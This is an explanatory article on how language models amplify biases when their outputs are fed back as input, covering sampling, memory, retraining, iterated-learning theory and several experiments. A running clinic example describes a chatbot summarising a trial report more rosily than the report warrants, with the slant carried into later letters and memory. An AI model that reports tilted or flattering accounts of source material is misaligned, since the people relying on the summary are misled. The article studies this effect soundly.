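# Bias amplification when language models build on their own earlier outputs

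## How a model's output becomes its input

Bias amplification is the strengthening of a systematic tendency through repetition. It can occur in large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, when text that a model has written is used as input for more writing or training. "Bias" here covers both harmful tendencies, such as a stereotype about nurses, and harmless ones, such as frequent use of long sentences. A loop is any process in which a model's output becomes input for the same model, a copy of it or its successor, and a generation is one pass through the loop.

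Language models commonly receive text that they or older models wrote. A chatbot writes its tenth reply from a transcript that includes the previous nine, a coding agent reads notes it saved the day before, and developers train new models partly on text from older ones. Some of these feedback loops amplify a model's tendencies, while others only preserve or weaken them.

### How a language model writes

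Given some text, a language model computes a score for every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities for the next token. *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), illustrates this with the phrase "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four words. The scores are 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that". The softmax function raises *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of the results, which gives probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

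Most systems then pick a word by sampling, which means drawing at random in proportion to the probabilities. Always picking the most likely word makes the text generic and repetitive. Because of sampling, the same model can give different answers to the same question, so a single answer is weak evidence of what the model tends to write.

A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours high-scoring words. The program divides every score by the temperature before applying softmax. A temperature of 1 changes nothing. At 0.5, the probability of "all" rises from 0.44 to 0.59 while that of "that" falls from 0.08 to 0.02, and at 0.1 "all" has a probability of 0.95. Temperatures above 1 make the probabilities more even. A low temperature therefore makes the model's most probable words more common in its text than its original probabilities would, which matters a good deal when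 that text becomes the model's input.

A model's output becomes its input almost at once, because the program appends each chosen token to the text and computes the next set of probabilities from the longer version. Even in this smallest of loops, repetition can reinforce itself. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) describes models that grow more confident in a passage as they repeat it. In an artificial reasoning task, the researchers trained a model on data in which one example in a thousand was a reasoning trace that went round in circles. These examples made little difference early in the model's writing, but once it had started to circle, the probability of circling again rose towards 1. In a model trained without such examples, that probability stayed roughly constant.

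### Weights and context

The probabilities depend on the model's weights and its context. The weights are the numbers inside the network, which training sets and which normally stay fixed while people use the model. The context is the text the model is processing at a given moment, including the developer's standing instructions, the user's messages and the model's own replies. A prompt changes only the context, so whatever a model picks up from a conversation is lost when the conversation ends unless some system stores it.

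Changing the weights takes training, which usually has three stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in very large collections of text. For each token, the training procedure computes a penalty of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, and adjusts the weights to reduce the penalty. Supervised fine-tuning applies the same procedure to a much smaller set of instructions paired with good responses. Preference training uses prompts that each have two or more candidate replies and a judgement of which is better, and it makes the preferred kind of reply more likely.

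### Three routes back

Suppose a clinic tries out a new booking system. Waiting times fall by 5%, and a third of the staff find it harder to use than the old one. The manager asks a chatbot to summarize the trial report, and it writes that the trial went well, with shorter waits and a few teething troubles. This summary is a little more positive than the report, though nothing in it is exactly false.

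The manager next asks for a letter to other clinics. The context now holds both the report and the summary, so the model bases the letter on text that already says the trial went well. This running context is the quickest route from a model's output back to its input. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) measured how often material from earlier replies carried over into later ones where it didn't belong. A second model checked 729 GPT-5.2 replies from 150 real conversations and flagged 14.3% of them. At least one flagged reply appeared in 39% of the conversations. In one case, a user who had received code for UMAP, a method of plotting complex data, asked for a different method. The new code kept a UMAP setting, which caused a bug.

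In long conversations, a model relies more on its own earlier output. When a transcript nears the context limit, many systems have the model summarise it and continue from the summary. *Context engineering* (He, 2026), a guide for developers who build on Anthropic's models, notes that this "compaction" covers the whole transcript, including earlier compactions. At the clinic, compaction could drop the original report and leave only "the trial went well".

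A memory store carries text from one session to another. An example from He is a research agent that notes which vertebrate has the shortest life, so that a later session can build on the finding instead of rediscovering it. Consumer products do something similar. According to OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*, the chatbot has drawn on both memories users asked it to save and insights from their past chats since April 2025. In June 2026 OpenAI launched a system built on "dreaming", which can pick up information without an explicit request. Users can check a summary of the stored memories and correct it. If the clinic's chatbot stores the note "booking trial: success", a conversation about next year's budget may start from those three words, with no report in the context to check them against.

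Training data is the slowest route and has the widest effect. A developer might gather conversations that users rated highly, including the clinic's, and fine-tune the next model on the replies. The cheerfulness would then be part of the model's weights, where users can't find and delete it, and could affect summaries unrelated to clinics. In the textbook's chapter on post-training, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) report that developers increasingly use language models to help write fine-tuning data. In one project they describe, a model paraphrased dangerous questions and wrote safe answers, which researchers then reviewed by hand. Adding as few as 500 of these examples to a large dataset made models substantially less harmful. This suggests that a modest amount of model-written text can also change a model's behaviour in ways developers didn't intend.

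Preference training also feeds model output back into training, because the candidate replies usually come from a language model. People may only choose between them, and sometimes another model makes that choice. If a person picks a cheerful summary over a flat one, training can make cheerfulness more likely, even though the person wrote neither summary. This kind of step, in which a person, model or test decides which outputs to keep or reward, is called selection.

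### Four outcomes that share a name

Writers on the subject often use "amplification" for any change a loop causes. At least four different things can happen to the clinic's cheerful tone, and they need different explanations.

It can grow, with each version rosier than the last. Temperature gives a simple mechanism. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) starts from an idealised case in which a model trains on unlimited data and learns it perfectly. If *P*ₜ stands for the model's next-token probabilities after round *t*, and *Q*ₜ for the proportions in the data used for the next round, then

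*P*ₜ₊₁ = *Q*ₜ

and the new model simply reproduces the data. Now let the data be the old model's own text, sampled at temperature τ. Each new probability is then proportional to the old one raised to the power 1/τ. With τ = 0.5 and the four words from the textbook, the probability of "all" goes from 0.44 to 0.59, then to 0.76 and to 0.92 after three rounds. The model had a mild preference to begin with, and the loop turned it into something close to a rule.

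At a temperature of 1, the same equation gives faithful transfer, and the probability of "all" stays at 0.44 in every generation. Such a loop can still spread a bias widely. The first summary may well be more positive than the human report it came from, but further passes don't increase that shift.

Variety can also disappear by chance because real data are limited. In a sample of 20 words, a word with a probability of 0.08 has about a one in five chance of not appearing. A model that learned only from a sample without the word would never write it. This is part of what happens in model collapse, the loss of rare content in models that train on generated text. Across many runs of this process, different words disappear, but chance doesn't change the average probability of each word.

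Finally, the text can return to the model's default, the kind of text it tends to produce whatever the starting point. A gloomy report then becomes more cheerful over the generations, and a jubilant one becomes less so. The loop amplifies cheerfulness in the gloomy report's chain, but that result is a poor guide to what will happen in other chains. *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs* reports behaviour of this type in loops that alternate between describing a picture and drawing the description.

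| Outcome | Average over many chains | Differences between chains |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of a trait | Keeps moving the way it leaned at the start | Opposite leanings move further apart |
| Faithful transfer | Level after the first output | Stay as they were |
| Random loss of variety | Level | Grow, while each chain becomes narrower |
| Return to the default | Moves towards one value, from above or below | Shrink |

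Real loops combine these cases. The survey *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) cites an experiment in which political bias grew over rounds of retraining even when the researchers limited model collapse. So a trait can grow for reasons other than lost variety, and fixing one problem may not fix the other.

### Telling the outcomes apart

Tests of most loops need two baselines. Comparing the last output with the human original gives the total change, and comparing it with the model's first output shows whether repetition added anything. Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) made the second comparison in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*. They gave a model a human-written text with an instruction to rephrase it, continue it or take inspiration from it, passed the output to a fresh copy of the model with the same instruction, and continued for 50 generations. They tested whether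 the texts at each generation could have come from the same distribution as those at generation one. In most conditions, this became less plausible as the chain went on.

Models can rank differently on toxicity after several generations than after one. In one comparison, Mistral-7B wrote less toxic text than Llama3-8B at the first step, but after nine generations Llama3-8B was much less toxic. An evaluation that stopped after one reply would have favoured the wrong model for use in a chain. Instructions to continue a text or take inspiration from it led to more positive writing than the instruction to rephrase it, so the clinic's summary would probably change more if a model were asked for a fresh article than for a paraphrase.

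Repeated runs help distinguish a consistent bias from chance drift. Perez and colleagues ran five chains from each of 20 starting texts, for every model and instruction. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study of cultural evolution* (Derex, Edmiston and colleagues, 2024) describes a model in which toolmakers each try to copy the previous person's handaxe. People cannot see size differences below about 3%, so every copy is slightly off. The axes get bigger in some chains and smaller in others, so the spread between chains widens while the average size stays the same. When participants resized handaxe images in the same way, the spread widened as predicted. A single chain could have been mistaken for evidence of a steady preference for large axes.

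The last requirement is a control without the loop, because other things also change over time. For instance, conversations get longer, and models handle long contexts less reliably. To separate the effect of length from that of the loop, Huang and colleagues took the 96 flagged replies in the three most common categories, replaced all the model's earlier replies with unrelated text of equal length, and regenerated the flagged replies. None of the 96 faults came back. Some would probably have disappeared anyway, because sampling is random and the researchers had selected these replies for being faulty. But if length alone had caused the faults, at least a few would probably have come back.

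For the training route, the equivalent is to retrain without the generated text. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026), a study of social bias in models that train on synthetic biographies, includes a comparison model trained repeatedly on only the human data. Any effect of repeated training itself should also appear in that model.

Good controls for this feedback loop are not always available. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human-AI Conversations* (2026) points out that when a model works with software tools, its own messages may be the only record of its earlier decisions. Deleting them to break the loop also removes part of the task. The paper also warns that a model asked to audit a conversation tends to anchor on the earlier reasoning if it can see it, which is a problem because the field relies heavily on models as judges.

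### Where chain experiments came from

In 1932 the psychologist Frederic Bartlett published *Remembering*, which describes how people retold folk tales and other material from memory, each working from the previous person's version. Psychologists now call this method a transmission chain. In the chapter *Experiments on Remembering* (reissued in 1995), Bartlett wrote that he aimed to study the combined effect of changes made by many individuals, and observed that a story or design passing through a group may end in a "thoroughly conventionalised form". Details dropped out, and what remained came to fit what the tellers already expected.

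Researchers on the evolution of language later took up the idea. Kirby (2017), in *Culture and biology in the origins of linguistic structure*, defines iterated learning as acquiring a behaviour by observing someone who acquired it in the same way. In one experiment that Kirby reviews, people passed a drawing down a chain, each copying the previous person's version. The drawings stayed as complex as the original when people could look at the previous drawing while copying it, but grew simpler with each generation when they had to draw from memory. Both groups made errors, so error alone cannot explain the difference. Kirby attributes it to a preference for simple shapes that may be too weak to detect in a single copy but builds up over many.

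Memory acted here as a bottleneck, a limit on how much passes from one generation to the next. Kirby and two colleagues created a bottleneck for language by inventing random names for 27 moving shapes and teaching each participant only half of them. The participant then had to name all 27, and those answers became the lesson for the next person. After ten generations the languages were far easier to learn, mainly because most of the words had disappeared, leaving only two in one chain. In a later experiment with the same design, pairs of participants also had to use the language to tell each other which picture they meant. These languages continued to distinguish between the pictures and developed regular parts, with one part of a word for the shape and another for its texture.

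## What iterated learning theory predicts

In these chains, drawings and languages moved towards forms that people found easy to learn or remember. To calculate how far they move, researchers replace the people with an idealised learner whose expectations are explicit numbers. Most of the theory uses a Bayesian learner, which combines its prior expectations with the evidence it receives.

### A chain of Bayesian learners

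A Bayesian learner considers a set of hypotheses about what produced its data. The prior, *P*(*h*), is the probability it gives to hypothesis *h* before it sees the data *d*. The likelihood, *P*(*d*|*h*), is the probability of those data if *h* is true. Bayes' rule combines the two into the posterior, which is the probability of the hypothesis after the learner has seen the data:

*P*(*h*|*d*) = *P*(*d*|*h*) *P*(*h*) / *P*(*d*)

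Here *P*(*d*) is the average probability of the data over all hypotheses, weighted by their priors. In an iterated learning chain, a learner receives data, computes the posterior, adopts one hypothesis and uses it to produce new data. The next learner has the same prior but sees only the new data.

Suppose copies of the clinic's chatbot form such a chain. Each copy reads a few remarks about the booking trial and decides between hypothesis A, that the trial went well, and hypothesis B, that it went badly. The prior is 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B. The copy then writes remarks for the next copy, and each remark has an 80% chance of matching the hypothesis the writer adopted.

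If only one remark passes between copies and it is favourable, the posterior for A is 0.6 × 0.8 divided by (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2), or 0.86. After an unfavourable remark it is 0.27. With two remarks, the posterior for A is 0.96 if both are favourable and 0.09 if neither is. If there is one of each, the remarks are equally likely under both hypotheses, so the posterior equals the prior, 0.6.

Bayes' rule gives the learner a posterior probability for each hypothesis but doesn't determine which one it adopts. A learner can sample, adopting each hypothesis with a probability equal to its posterior, so a posterior of 0.86 for A leads it to adopt A about 86 times in 100. It can also maximise by always adopting the most probable hypothesis, in which case it adopts A every time, whether the posterior is 0.86 or 0.51. Temperature is the obvious counterpart to this choice in a language model, since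 a setting of 1 resembles sampling and a very low setting resembles maximising.

### Why samplers settle at the prior

In *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, Griffiths and Kalish (2007) proved that a chain of samplers converges to the prior. After enough generations, the probability that a learner holds a hypothesis equals that hypothesis's prior probability, whatever data the chain started from.

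The core of the proof is that the prior reproduces itself. Imagine many chains side by side, in which the current learners hold each hypothesis in proportion to its prior. Their data then occur with probability *P*(*d*), and the share of next learners who adopt *h* is

Σ *P*(*h*|*d*) *P*(*d*) = Σ *P*(*d*|*h*) *P*(*h*) = *P*(*h*)

where both sums run over all possible data. The first step is Bayes' rule, and the second works because the probabilities of all the data that *h* could produce add up to 1. In the booking example with one remark, a population with 60% holding A writes favourable remarks 56% of the time. Readers of those remarks adopt A with probability 0.857, which contributes 48 percentage points. Readers of the unfavourable remarks contribute another 12, and the total is 60% again.

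Griffiths and Kalish also give an informal explanation. The first data set is a single piece of information whose influence fades along the chain, while the prior influences every learner. If every chain starts with a chatbot that holds B, and each chatbot passes one remark to the next, the share holding A rises from 0 to 39%, 53% and 57% over three generations. With two remarks, the share rises to 29%, 43% and 51%. A wider bottleneck slows the return to the prior, but the share converges to 60% in both cases.

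An individual chain never stops switching between A and B, and it spends 60% of its time at A. This is the return to a default, one of the four outcomes described earlier.

The result depends on every learner having the same prior and on the chain being able to reach every hypothesis from every other. The second condition would fail if remarks always matched the hypothesis behind them and the two hypotheses never produced the same remark, because each chain would then keep its first hypothesis.

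### How maximisers exaggerate

If the chatbots maximise and each generation writes two remarks, a new chatbot adopts A after two favourable remarks or one of each, because one of each leaves the probability of A at 0.6. It adopts B only after two unfavourable remarks. A chatbot that holds A writes two unfavourable remarks 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2), while one that holds B writes at least one favourable remark 36% of the time. A chain at B is therefore nine times as likely to switch in the next generation as a chain at A, so in the long run the chain holds A 90% of the time.

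The exaggeration disappears when each copy reads only one remark. A single remark always outweighs the prior, so the next copy adopts the view in that remark. The chance of a switch is 20% in both directions, so the chain holds A only 50% of the time, which is less than the prior probability of A.

| Remarks per generation | Samplers holding A | Maximisers holding A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 50% |
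| 2 | 60% | 90% |
| 3 | 60% | 50% |
| 4 | 60% | 87% |
| 20 | 60% | 82% |

Ties account for the pattern. With an odd number of remarks there is always a majority, and a prior of 0.6 is too weak to overturn it. With an even number, the remarks can be evenly split, and A wins every tie. A sampler would instead choose B in some of those ties, in proportion to its probability.

The strength of the prior hardly affects a maximiser. If the prior for A were 0.51 instead of 0.6, a maximiser would still choose A in every tie, and the chain would still hold A 90% of the time. The same is true for any prior from there up to about 0.94. Above that, a maximiser keeps A even after two unfavourable remarks.

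Griffiths and Kalish found the same thing in an example with two languages that use the same word for some objects. A learner can't tell from those words which language the speaker used, so a maximiser chooses the language with the higher prior. If one language has a prior of 0.6, the two share words for half the objects and the error rate is 5%, their formula predicts that maximisers will speak that language 95% of the time. If the languages use different words for every object, it predicts 50%.

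In *Innateness and Culture in the Evolution of Language*, Dowman, Kirby and Griffiths studied a larger case. Each of their artificial languages assigns each of four meanings to one of four classes, much as English assigns verbs to different ways of forming the past tense, so there are 256 possible languages. The prior slightly favoured regular languages, meaning those that put many meanings in the same class. The four completely regular languages had a combined prior of about 2%. Maximisers ended up with one of those four languages 58% of the time when they saw ten examples per generation, 70% with six examples and 84% with three. When every language had the same prior, no clear preference emerged, so the chain needed some bias to amplify.

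A tighter bottleneck increased the exaggeration in Dowman and colleagues' model, whereas a single remark removed it in the booking example. In the model, three examples often leave a meaning unseen, so the learner has to fill the gap from its prior. A single remark about the booking trial leaves no such gap. The exaggeration therefore depends on how often the data leave the decision open, and the amount of data is only a rough guide to that.

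In the journal article *Innateness and culture in the evolution of language* (2007), Kirby, Dowman and Griffiths argued that iterated learning can hide the strength of an inborn bias from natural selection, because weak and strong biases can produce much the same languages. *Simplicity and Specificity in Language* argues that a feature found in nearly all languages is therefore no proof of a strong constraint in the mind. Likewise, if a model repeatedly builds on its own outputs and ends up with nearly uniform text, that is poor evidence that it started with a strong bias, because a learner that always picks the most probable option can produce such text from a preference of 51 to 49.

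### Chains of people

*Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026), which applies the theory to language models, cites a 2007 experiment on how people learn the relationship between two quantities. Participants saw a horizontal bar and set the height of a vertical one, with feedback during training. Their answers in a later test became the training material for the next person in the chain. Some chains began with the rule that longer horizontal bars go with taller vertical ones, and others began with the reverse rule, a curve or random pairs.

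*Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* describes people as reaching a rising straight line within one to four generations from any starting point. In the full results, however, 28 of the 32 chains had settled on a rising line after nine generations, three had settled on a falling line and one hadn't settled. This fits a prior that strongly favours rising lines and gives some weight to falling ones. It also fits a chain of maximisers with a weaker preference for rising lines. The experiment can't distinguish the two because it didn't separately measure the strength of the preference. Earlier work had already shown that people learn rising lines most easily, so the theory did predict the direction of the change.

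In experiments by Reali and Griffiths (2009), people judged the frequency of an event with two outcomes, such as a coin toss or the use of one of two words for an object. The prior has only a weak effect on a single judgement, so the researchers studied it with chains of judgements. The human chains moved towards the extremes, where one word was used almost every time. *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (Zhu and Griffiths, 2024) describes these results and compares them with those from a language model.

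People's priors differ, which makes the mathematics less transparent. *Interindividual Variation Refuses to Go Away* reports that Navarro and colleagues (2018) showed that stronger biases prevail when a chain mixes learners with different biases, a result they summed up as "extremists win".

The booking example shows how this can happen even with samplers. Suppose half the chatbots have the usual prior of 0.6 for A and the other half are pessimists with a prior of 0.05, so the average prior is 0.325. If each generation's chatbot is drawn at random from the two kinds and two remarks pass from each generation to the next, the chain holds A about 27% of the time. This is below the average prior because evidence rarely changes the pessimists' conclusion, while the pessimists' remarks have more effect on the other chatbots. A loop that combines different models could behave the same way, so the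 average of their separate tendencies may be a poor forecast.

### A guarantee of amplification

Ren, Guo and colleagues (2024) extended the theory to language models in *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution*. In their account, each generation has three phases. A new agent first learns from its predecessor's examples. It then goes through a form of selection, in which it carries out a task or receives feedback that rules out unsuitable hypotheses. Finally, it writes examples for the next agent.

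Ren and colleagues' first proposition is that, after enough generations, every agent will put all its probability on one hypothesis. Among the hypotheses that survive the middle phase, this one is a stationary point of the prior, such as a local peak. The second proposition concerns in-context learning, in which a model picks up a pattern from examples in its prompt while its weights stay fixed. If another agent with the same prior wrote the examples, the model in effect selects the most probable hypothesis and writes from it. Together, the two propositions imply that a language model is a maximiser, and Ren and colleagues conclude that its bias is "guaranteed to be amplified generation-by-generation".

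The proofs assume that all agents have the same prior, that they update by Bayes' rule, that the middle phase is a perfect filter and that each generation passes on enough examples. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that practical systems break some of these assumptions but expect the general trend to hold. The booking example meets the first two assumptions and needs no filter, so it is a fair test of the last assumption.

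With two remarks per generation, the chain favours A but never settles there. It leaves A in 4% of generations, and no chatbot is ever more than 96% sure. With one remark there is no amplification. Many remarks bring a different problem, because the proof treats the examples as if they perfectly represented the hypothesis behind them. A chatbot that holds B would then always write exactly 80% unfavourable remarks, and its successor would always adopt B, so the chain would stay at B forever even though the prior favours A.

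Because real samples vary, a chain that starts at B does eventually leave it, but with 20 remarks this takes about 385 generations on average. Ren and colleagues note that too many examples slow the process down. The phrase "stationary point" can also describe a chain stuck at B, even though such a chain has amplified nothing. Griffiths and Kalish had been more cautious, expecting maximisers to be "approximately centered" on the peak of the prior and noting that no explicit long-run results existed for the corresponding statistical method with a discrete set of hypotheses.

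The second proposition has a similar weakness, because its proof needs so many examples that only one hypothesis remains plausible. Sampling and maximising then give the same answer, and the prior has no influence. With fewer examples, the model's next output comes from an average over hypotheses, weighted by their posterior probabilities. Griffiths and Kalish's proof for samplers also covers learners who average in this way. An ideal Bayesian model that writes at a temperature of 1 should therefore return to its prior without amplifying its bias beyond that.

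The guarantee doesn't hold in general. Amplification beyond the prior requires a learner that tends to choose the most probable hypothesis, data that often fit more than one hypothesis, and enough generations for the chain to move away from its starting point.

The evidence for the filter's role is stronger. In a simulation with explicitly Bayesian agents, Ren and colleagues used four objects (a circle and a box, each in red and blue) and four possible names. The prior favoured naming systems that can be described briefly, and the briefest to describe gives every object the same name. Without a communication task, this useless system gradually took over. When agents also had to identify objects from their names, a systematic one took over instead, with one part of the name for colour and another for shape. This happened whether the chain started from arbitrary names or from a single name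 for everything. Kirby's human chains had shown the same difference between people who had to use the language with a partner and people who did not.

### Guessing rules and inventing acronyms

Ren and colleagues then tested chains of GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 3 Haiku and Mixtral-8x7B, all from 2024 or earlier. In the main task, some objects switch on a light and others don't. A model sees a few sets of objects, each with the state of the light, and writes a rule that marks each object as "on", "off" or "undetermined". It then uses the rule to write new examples for the next generation. With five objects there are 243 possible rules, few enough for the researchers to calculate a probability for each from the model's token probabilities.

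They tracked entropy, a measure of how evenly the probability is spread over the rules. It fell almost to zero over the generations as nearly all the probability moved to one rule, and it fell faster at lower temperatures. An ideal learner in the booking example can't do this, because two noisy remarks never justify more than 96% confidence. The fall fits the idea that a low temperature brings a model closer to maximising. But it doesn't show that the prior favoured the winning rule, since the probability in a chain could concentrate just as strongly on a rule reached by accident.

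To address that, the researchers introduced a bias. They renamed the fifth object "screen" and added an instruction to turn off the screen after the experiment. The instruction is irrelevant to whether the screen affects the light, but it made the models more likely to write "screen: off" in the rule. The researchers varied the strength of the bias across six versions of the prompt. When the examples gave weak evidence, the probability of "screen: off" rose to 1 under five of the six prompts. When the true rule had four objects switching on the light, the examples gave more evidence against the bias, and it grew less easily.

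This is good evidence that a loop can turn an irrelevant hint into a firm conclusion. It is less clear how far the result exceeded the prior, because the researchers couldn't measure the prior over rules without giving the model at least one example.

Another experiment compared ways of checking the rule. Each chain started from eight examples that fitted two rules, and the researchers treated the rule with "screen: off" as correct. In the imitation-only version, each generation learned from the last. With self-refinement, the model checked its own rule against the original eight examples and revised it. With external checking, a program reported the rule's errors. The table gives the average number of original examples that the final rule fitted, followed by the share of runs in which the rule fitted all eight and had "screen: off".

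| Model | Imitation only | Self-refinement | External checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, older version | 4.8 of 8; 15% | 7.0 of 8; 20% | 7.7 of 8; 45% |
| GPT-3.5, newer version | 5.6 of 8; 0% | 6.6 of 8; 35% | 7.4 of 8; 55% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 6.4 of 8; 30% | 7.0 of 8; 15% | 7.5 of 8; 50% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 5.5 of 8; 10% | No result | 6.5 of 8; 30% |

With imitation alone, the rules drifted away from the evidence that had started the chain. External checking restored most of the lost accuracy for Claude and both versions of GPT-3.5, but less than half of it for Mixtral. Self-refinement also helped the models explain more of the examples, but made Claude less likely to find the correct rule. With only ten target rules, small differences between the percentages mean little.

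Checking didn't remove the planted bias. Under external checking, the share of chains that ended with "screen: off" ranged from 30% for Mixtral to 100% for the newer GPT-3.5, and no model had a lower share than with imitation alone. The program could only catch errors that contradicted the eight examples, and "screen: off" fitted all of them. In this experiment the bias happened to point to the correct answer. A fact-checker at the clinic could likewise correct a wrong waiting time but leave an overly cheerful interpretation of the right one.

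The second task had no explicit rule. A model received 20 acronyms, each with a list of words it could stand for, and wrote 20 more. The new acronyms became the examples for the next generation. The researchers called an acronym "easy" if it was itself a common word, and varied the number of easy ones in the first 20 examples. The final share of easy acronyms averaged 44% when the first set had 2, and was between 92% and 98% when it had 4, 6, 8 or 10.

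The tendency clearly grew from its starting level, but the results are consistent with both a maximiser and a sampler. If the model would write about 95% easy acronyms with no examples to follow, returning to that default would produce the same figures. Chains that started with only easy acronyms could have helped to distinguish the two, because samplers with that default should have moved back down towards 95%.

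When Ren and colleagues passed on only the hard acronyms, the final share of easy ones was between 22% and 50%, far lower than in most of the unfiltered chains. Their averages show a drop from the starting share only for chains that began with 8 easy acronyms, although they describe the final share as lower than at the start. In chains that began with 2, the share rose from 10% to 22%. The filter weakened the tendency toward easy acronyms but did not reverse it. They also report that a preference-trained model wrote longer and longer answers.

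### Reading out a model's expectations

If a chain of samplers ends at the prior, a researcher can run the chain to find the prior. Zhu and Griffiths did this with GPT-4 at a temperature of 1, running 100 chains of 12 steps for each task. To study its expectations about lifespan, they gave the model a man's current age and asked what age he would reach. They then used a program to draw a new current age at random between 1 and the predicted lifespan, and asked again. The program produced the data at every step, so the experiment tested only how the model drew conclusions from the data.

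The chains produced distributions broadly similar to those from human experiments on lifespans, film earnings, the reigns of pharaohs and other quantities. For estimates of cause and effect, Zhu and Griffiths also tested the recovered prior against new judgements by GPT-4. They compared a Bayesian model using this prior with one using a uniform prior, which treats all causal strengths as equally likely. For causes that produce an effect, the models' predictions had correlations of 0.86 and 0.85 with GPT-4's judgements. For causes that prevent an effect, the correlations were 0.79 and 0.72, but the recovered prior gave a slightly higher average error. The chains therefore captured something about GPT-4's prior, but in this task the recovered prior improved little on the uniform one.

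Zhu and Griffiths then asked about unprecedented events, such as the arrival of superhuman AI, zero carbon emissions and a colony on Mars. The answers looked plausible, but there was no human prior to compare them with.

Their coin-toss result was harder to interpret. GPT-4 was given the number of heads in ten tosses and predicted the number in 100 more. A program then made ten new tosses, using the predicted proportion as the probability of heads. Over generations, most chains ended near all heads or all tails, as the human ones had. If these results reflected GPT-4's prior, that prior would treat most coins as almost completely biased.

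Cui and Yu (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?*, offer a simpler explanation, in which the model could have no prior and only repeat the proportion it sees, predicting 70 heads in 100 after seeing 7 in 10. Chance moves the count up or down in each generation until all ten tosses come out the same. The model then predicts 100 heads or none, and the chain can't leave that state. The number of heads doesn't change on average, so a chain that starts with 3 heads in 10 has a 30% chance of ending at all heads. The procedure alone would produce the U-shaped result, as a "false prior".

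This is the random loss of variety described earlier. The argument also applies to people who simply repeat the proportion they observe, so a U-shaped result in a human chain needs the same scrutiny.

Cui and Yu test models by varying the starting point of the chain. Chains of samplers should end in the same distribution wherever they start, while the final distribution of chains that only repeat proportions should still depend on the start. In the coin task, GPT-4o mini matched the pattern expected from repeating proportions almost exactly, even at temperature 1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3.1 70B each gave the same distribution from every start, as samplers would. The two Claude models' distributions centred on fair coins, and Llama's leaned towards tails.

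GPT-4o always ended at all heads, seemingly because it avoided predicting zero heads and so could not get stuck there. Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google, tended to end at zero heads instead. In the lifespan task, all six models behaved like samplers.

Developers have since replaced these models, but the results show that temperature alone doesn't determine whether a model samples or maximises. At a temperature of 1, different models followed different rules in one task, and GPT-4o mini changed its behaviour between tasks. Predicting that a loop will exaggerate a bias therefore requires testing the particular model on the particular task.

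### Are language models Bayesian learners?

Language models are not built to list hypotheses and apply Bayes' rule, and Zhu and Griffiths acknowledge that neural networks are far from ideal Bayesian learners. Defenders of the theory answer that it only has to describe what a learner does. Griffiths and Kalish use Bayesian inference to describe the problem a learner solves, regardless of the mechanism. Their "prior" includes everything that makes a hypothesis easier or harder to adopt, such as memory limits and habits carried over from other tasks. Zhu and Griffiths, like Ren and colleagues, also rely on theoretical work that treats in-context learning as approximate Bayesian inference.

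*Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* goes further, arguing that the method of inference isn't essential because any process of imperfect learning followed by imperfect reproduction will show similar dynamics. The booking example counts against a strong version of this claim. Imperfect copying is enough to make a chain change, but it doesn't determine where the chain ends up. In the example, the same prior and the same kind of data lead to 60%, 90% or 50%, depending on the decision rule and the number of remarks.

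The broad definition of a prior also risks making the theory circular. If the prior is whatever a chain converges to, no result could contradict the theory. An independent measurement, such as Zhu and Griffiths' comparison with new causal judgements or Cui and Yu's variation of the starting point, avoids this problem. The theory for samplers failed such a test on the coin-toss results from GPT-4o mini.

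The theory is also harder to apply in practice because a language model's prior depends on its prompt. In one of Ren and colleagues' examples, the object "E" had a 6% chance of receiving the label "off". Renaming it "screen" made "on" the most likely label, and adding a sentence about turning off the screen then shifted the preference towards "off". At the clinic, each pass may come with a different instruction, first for a summary, then for a letter, then for a budget note. The copies of the chatbot would then have different priors despite sharing the same weights, so the chain might have no single default to return to.

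Training loops can also break the assumption of a shared prior if each round continues from the latest model, because the learner's prior then changes along with its data. Reinitialisation, or starting every round from the same original model, keeps the prior fixed and so comes much closer to the chain that Griffiths and Kalish analysed.

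## Passing a text from model to model

Copies of a model can pass a text along a chain without any training, as in the telephone-game experiment by Perez and colleagues. Each copy receives only the latest text, whereas a model in a conversation receives the whole history. This setup resembles the chain that Griffiths and Kalish analysed, which returns to the learner's prior. Experiments can test whether chains of ordinary texts do the same, and how much of the original text remains.

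### Measuring the pull

Perez and colleagues used six models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini, two sizes of Llama 3, Mistral-7B and the larger Mixtral-8x7B. They started with ten news articles, five scientific abstracts and five social media comments. Across the three instructions ("rephrase", "take inspiration" and "continue"), they ran 1,800 chains of 50 steps.

A classifier scored every text for toxicity, meaning rude or disrespectful language, from 0 to 1. Another program used a list of rated words to score positivity from −1 to 1. A standard formula estimated reading difficulty from sentence length and the share of long words, and a character count gave the text's length.

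To see where the chains were heading, the researchers compared each property at the end of a chain with its value in the human text, and fitted a straight line:

final = *I* + *s* × initial

The slope *s* shows how much of an initial difference between two texts remains after 50 steps. At a slope of 0, all chains end at the same average value, *I*, wherever they start. Putting the final value back into the equation predicts the result of another 50 steps. If *s* is between −1 and 1, repeating this leads to a resting point, where the value stops changing:

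resting point = *I* / (1 − *s*)

Perez and colleagues call this point an attractor and define its strength as 1 − |*s*|, so the pull grows as *s* nears zero.

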